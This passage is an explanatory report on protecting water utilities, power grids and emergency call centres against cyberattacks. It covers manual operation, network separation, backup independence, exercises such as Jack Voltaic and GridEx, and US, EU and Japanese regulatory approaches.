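Developers of such models must also report serious incidents, which the act defines to include any death and any "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A single death linked to a failed emergency call could therefore qualify if an AI model had led to it. A blackout that operators reversed within hours, like the one in Kyiv in 2016, probably would not qualify as an irreversible disruption.

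## What keeps essential services and emergency calls working during an attack?

Most of the measures that keep services running during an attack are old and fairly simple, and they apply whether or not the attacker uses AI. Plant operators can take controllers off the public internet, separate their networks, fit mechanical safety devices and practise running the plant by hand. Emergency centres can send calls to a neighbouring centre, dispatch crews on paper and fall back on radio. Manual operation has the best record in real attacks. A backup is much less useful if it depends on the same supplier, cable or power source as the system it replaces. Many small organisations can't afford even the basic precautions.

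### Where each measure interrupts an attack

An attack on a plant has several steps, and each measure interrupts a different one:

| Measure | What it interrupts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the public internet | An outsider's direct route to the equipment | Intruders can still come through the office network |
| Separating office and industrial networks | The route from a stolen office password to the pumps | Forgotten or temporary connections |
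| Independent physical safety devices | The step from a harmful command to broken equipment or injury | They protect people and machines but may stop the service |
| Manual operation | The step from disabled controls to a lost service | It needs enough trained people |
| Spare parts | The step from broken equipment to a long outage | Large custom-made machines are expensive to duplicate |

Controllers are often connected to the internet so that, for example, an engineer can check a pump from home or a contractor can maintain it from another city. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners who must have remote access to move it to a private connection. It also advises replacing default passwords, as summarised in WaterISAC's *CISA Fact Sheet*.

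Owners can close these openings quickly once they know about them. In October 2024 the security company Censys found almost 400 control screens for water systems on the public internet. Forty had no login, and 264 let anyone watch but not change anything. The EPA worked with the software's supplier and the utilities, and by May 2025 fewer than 6 per cent of the screens still allowed either kind of access, according to Virginia Wright, who manages an engineering programme at Idaho National Laboratory (*Testimony of Virginia Wright*, 2026). All the screens used the same software, which made the job unusually easy. *Cyberattacks On Water Utilities Renew Dem Calls For Regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that hackers still attacked at least 30 water systems in summer 2026 through well-known weaknesses with simple fixes.

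Separating the office network from the network that controls equipment helps when an attacker has already broken into the office network. A firewall between the two can block everything except a few approved connections. A one-way gateway is stricter, because its hardware carries data in only one direction. Office staff can see how full a tank is, but nobody can send a command back through the gateway. The Siemens advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommends such gateways for some connections. Malware can still enter a completely separate network on a contractor's laptop or a USB drive.

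In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme that asks operators to prepare to cut their connections in a crisis. It assumes that attackers are already in the industrial network and that operators can't trust their phone company, internet provider or suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) explains that the aim is to keep essential services running instead of shutting everything down. If Colonial Pipeline had practised running its pipeline in isolation, it might have kept the fuel flowing in 2021.

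Mechanical safety devices, such as pressure relief valves, still work if all of this fails. In January 2024 a Russian hacking group broke into the control systems of water utilities in three Texas towns, and storage tanks overflowed. A float valve, which closes mechanically when a tank is full, might have prevented the overflows. The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh gave weaker protection because they were computers, so attackers could alter them too.

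Wright's programme promotes cyber-informed engineering, which means designing equipment so that a successful hack can't cause the worst outcomes. In Idaho, 66 per cent of the water projects that the state's revolving loan fund supported for 2026 committed to using it, rising to 85 per cent for 2027. These are promises in funding applications, so they don't yet show that the finished plants will be safer.

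### Running a plant by hand

Utilities have often kept working without their computers. Ransomware attacks in California, New Jersey and Nevada forced water or wastewater utilities to run by hand temporarily, according to the US Government Accountability Office's May 2026 testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. When hackers linked to Iran attacked a Pennsylvania water system in November 2023, staff stopped pumping at one station and operated the system manually.

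Wright told Congress that manual operation had saved lives. She gave no figures, but staff who can open a valve with a wrench can keep a town's water running during an attack. She also warned that utilities could lose this ability as they modernise, since the old equipment that makes them vulnerable is often what lets staff run them by hand.

Manual operation takes a lot of people. Suppose a utility has 20 pumping stations, and each needs a visit every four hours that takes 40 minutes, including the drive. One round takes 800 minutes of work, and one person can do only 240 minutes of it in four hours, so the utility needs four people at a time, or 12 a day in eight-hour shifts. A utility with five operators could keep this up for a day or so, but not for weeks.

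The American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities and professionals, recommends a "Day without Automation" exercise, in which staff work out how they would cope without digital systems. The exercise costs little and can reveal problems that an untested plan may miss, such as a missing key or a valve that has rusted shut, while they are still easy to fix.

A replacement controller is of little use without a copy of the old one's program, and the attack may have altered or encrypted a copy stored on the same network. CI Fortify therefore asks operators to document their systems, back up important files and practise replacing equipment.

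### Keeping emergency calls connected

An emergency centre that can't take calls can send them to a neighbouring centre, as Suisun City did, if the neighbour has enough staff. The centre in the earlier queueing example, with ten call takers and 150 calls an hour, had an average wait of one second. If it also took 150 calls an hour from an identical neighbour, it would be working at full capacity and the queue would keep growing. If five of the neighbour's call takers came over and there were desks for them, the average wait would be about two seconds. Dispatchers at the receiving centre also need the other area's maps and a way to radio its crews.

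Separate network paths protect against a cut cable or a failed switch. They have to be physically separate, because two phone companies may rent space in the same cable. After the 2012 derecho, the FCC required phone companies that serve 911 centres to certify each year what they had done about separate circuits, backup power and network monitoring. A backup generator needs regular tests under a realistic load and enough fuel to last until a delivery can get through.

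Dispatching crews on paper removes the dependence on software. It works best if staff have printed maps, blank forms and an up-to-date list of crews, and have practised using them. Call flooding requires a different fallback, such as a backup number. That fallback may be needed for a long time, since one of the centres in CISA's *Real World Case Studies* suffered call flooding over several years.

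Satellite links and amateur radio can work when local networks don't. In a June 2022 exercise led by tribal nations, participants switched off their phones to simulate an earthquake that had cut off all communications. They used amateur radio, which can run on batteries or solar power, to request a truck that provides mobile coverage through a satellite, according to FirstNet, the US network for emergency responders. Domestic Preparedness, apparently describing the same exercise, reports that radio conditions were poor but an email sent by radio got through.

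The exercise shows that trained volunteers can get a message out without phones or the internet, but one message is far less than a busy dispatch centre handles. The truck also came from AT&T, which would have been less able to help if it had been the target of an attack. Satellite service can also fail in an attack, as Viasat's customers found in 2022.

### Warnings that people can check

Authentication lets equipment check who sent an alert. The sender's computer uses a secret key to add a digital signature to the message, and the receiver checks the signature before passing the alert on. If someone has forged or altered the message, the check fails. A siren that accepted only signed commands would reject forged ones.

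A digital signature on an alert can't show that the sender is right or honest. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert through the official system, and people waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones. The agency then began requiring two people to approve an alert. This rule also makes it harder for an intruder to send an alert with a single stolen password, but it could delay a real warning if only one person is on duty at night.

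Sending warnings through several channels limits the damage when one fails. Suppose phone alerts reach 70 per cent of residents, sirens 40 per cent and broadcasts 30 per cent, each independently. About 13 per cent of residents would miss all three. If an attack disabled the phone alerts, 42 per cent would miss both of the others. Residents can also check a suspicious message against another channel.

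### When the backup fails too

Backups are most valuable when they fail for different reasons from the main system. Suppose a call centre has two phone connections and each is down 1 per cent of the time. As with the power and phone failures discussed earlier, independent connections would both be down only 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose the connections share a cable, and that damage to the cable causes half of each connection's downtime. The cable is down 0.5 per cent of the time, and each connection fails for its own reasons about another 0.5 per cent:

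Both down ≈ 0.5% + (0.5% × 0.5%) ≈ 0.5% of the time

The centre would lose both connections for about 44 hours a year, roughly 50 times as long as before, although each connection alone is just as reliable. A third connection through the same cable would hardly help, because cable failures would still cut off all three for about 44 hours a year. Moving one of the two connections to another route would reduce the outage far more.

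A backup can fail along with the main system if both depend on the same cable, company, location or power supply. Agencies that used CodeRED lost both its alerts and their access to the federal warning system. A single storm can hit both a county's main call centre and its backup. Two radio networks may rely on the same power line, and a generator may rely on fuel from a petrol station whose pumps need electricity.

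An emergency centre that buys two services may not know that both sellers use the same subcontractor. In June 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a lesson on a loss of telecommunications that it attributed to poor oversight of a contractor (*Lessons Learned Posted*, 2026).

Attackers make the problem worse because they can look for something the main system and its backup share. For example, if one administrator password opens both servers, an intruder who steals it can get into both. Keeping one copy of the data offline, with a separate password, prevents the stolen password from giving access to every copy.

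### What exercises have found

The US Army's Cyber Institute ran a series of exercises, called Jack Voltaic, to test how cities would respond to attacks on several services. The 2018 exercise in Houston simulated a cyberattack combined with a hurricane. It brought together 200 people from 44 organisations, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications.

The 2020 Jack Voltaic exercise covered the port cities of Charleston and Savannah. Its designers began with small problems and kept the cause unclear for as long as possible, to see when each organisation would recognise an attack and ask for help. The Army Cyber Institute's *Jack Voltaic 3.0* reports that there was no standard for declaring a cyber incident, and that many city agencies still needed complete response plans and communication networks. The US military had a policy for helping cities during a cyberattack, but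 nobody had practised using it.

These findings suggest that agencies could lose hours before they switch to their backups. However, the 2020 exercise was a one-day online discussion of a scenario in each city, so it could reveal missing plans but couldn't test whether a generator would start or whether staff could run a waterworks by hand.

GridEx, the electricity industry's large biennial exercise, has found similar problems with coordination. The 2021 exercise included coordinated physical attacks and cyberattacks on the grid and widespread loss of landline and mobile phones. Its organisers recommended closer coordination between the electricity and telecommunications industries, according to Utility Dive. After the November 2025 exercise, they recommended better communication during a large emergency between the organisations that oversee the grid and the industry's leadership council,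 according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. The two recommendations involve different organisations, so the later one doesn't show that the earlier one was ignored.

The US Department of Energy's annual Liberty Eclipse exercise is more realistic because power companies defend physical equipment against simulated attacks. Wright told Congress that water utilities have no comparable exercise. Her laboratory is expanding a water test site that could host one, but the site still lacked treatment equipment in May 2026.

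Cities may also struggle to keep practising. The Army's report found that they lacked the staff to design such exercises themselves and would need cheap or free help. Congressional funding for the Jack Voltaic exercises has since run out, according to AFCEA's *What Does the Future Hold for Jack Voltaic Cyber Exercise?*.

### Why known measures go undone

Small utilities have few customers to share the cost of security. If a security specialist costs $100,000 a year, that comes to $1 per household for a utility serving 100,000 households and $100 per household for one serving 1,000. About 81 per cent of US community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). These small systems also have to meet legal standards for clean water out of the same budget.

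The law requires larger utilities to assess their risks and write emergency plans, but they certify their own work. More than 70 per cent of the systems that EPA inspected between September 2023 and its 2024 enforcement notice were violating basic requirements. In 2024, EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 large systems and found serious security weaknesses in 97, which together serve about 26.6 million people.

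Some utilities don't know that a contractor has put their controllers on the internet, so security advice has to reach contractors too. A utility could require its contractors to list every remote connection, but it would need someone who can check the list.

In March 2023 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include the cybersecurity of operational technology in their regular inspections of water systems. Opponents sued, arguing that EPA had skipped the required procedure and exceeded its powers, and the agency withdrew the rule that October. EPA has since concluded that it has little authority to require risk assessments from wastewater plants and small drinking water systems.

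Federal help may shrink as well. The Department of Homeland Security's 2027 budget request would cut spending on infrastructure assessments and related work to about 58 per cent of its 2026 level. It would cut CISA's work with outside organisations, which includes technical help for utilities, by about 65 per cent. Congress has also created water security programmes without specifying money for them. *Rep. Cisneros Introduces Legislation to Reauthorize Water Resilience and Cybersecurity Funding* (2026) describes a bill that would renew technology grants for small and disadvantaged water systems, but Congress would still have to decide whether to fund them.

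Next Generation 911 is similarly short of money. A federal study in 2018 estimated that a nationwide system would cost between $9.5 billion and $12.7 billion over ten years. Federal grants in 2019 came to about $109 million, around 1 per cent of that. State and local governments pay most of the cost, often through fees on phone bills, and some states have spent part of the fees on other things. Centres still waiting for the new network find it harder to send calls to a distant centre during an attack.

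### Should governments require these measures?

The case for a mandate is that hackers were still getting in through default passwords in 2026, after years of voluntary advice. A utility also pays the full cost of its security, while residents and hospitals bear much of the harm from an outage, so a manager who looks only at the utility's budget will tend to spend too little.

Opponents reply that small utilities don't have the money or staff to follow such a rule. The high rate of violations among larger utilities supports their argument, because it shows that a legal duty can exist for years without changing much. The Congressional Research Service also notes doubts about whether water regulators know enough about cybersecurity, and says that collecting utilities' assessments in one place could create a target for hackers.

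US proposals in 2026 try to answer these objections in different ways. Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 7 August. It would let the EPA assess utilities, set tiered standards and order utilities to fix serious weaknesses, according to Water Online (2026). *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) argues that more federal oversight has to come with more resources. The sponsors propose $300 million a year, while *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (CyberScoop, 2026) gives $600 million, perhaps because it counts $300 million for each of two funds. The bill went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

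Another bill would let an independent organisation write the standards under EPA's supervision, much as NERC does for the electricity grid. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) says it supports this. An association of large water utilities wants help without "burdensome" new regulation, Water Online (2026) reports. Most water systems are separate, whereas a failure in one part of the grid can spread across several states. This weakens the case for identical rules everywhere, but one water system can still serve millions of people.

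The White House and Texas have also started a pilot in which security companies find and fix utilities' weaknesses for free. Volunteers and security specialists launched a Water Watch Center in August to support utilities with few resources, according to SecurityWeek's *US Water Systems Get Cyber Boost From New Senate Bill*. Australia has published *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, which also uses the CI Fortify name and focuses on keeping essential services running in a crisis.

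The EU relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 directive (2022) requires most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care to manage supplier risks, keep backups and plan how to continue operating. They must give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The most important organisations can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law. The directive also exempts most organisations with fewer than 50 staff, including many small waterworks.

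In August 2026, Japan drafted guidelines with about 150 measures for sectors including finance, railways and electricity. The guidelines warn that closed networks are "not necessarily safe" and tell companies to prepare to recover from successful attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. The thinking behind CI Fortify is similar. Nobody seems to have shown whether the American, European or Japanese approach leads to fewer or shorter outages.

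Fewer than 10 per cent of US community water systems serve 10,000 people or more, but they supply 84 per cent of customers. Enforcing standards for those systems would protect most people without burdening the smallest utilities. Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer still supply about 23 million people. Sending someone to disconnect their exposed controllers would probably help these systems more than giving them another document to sign.
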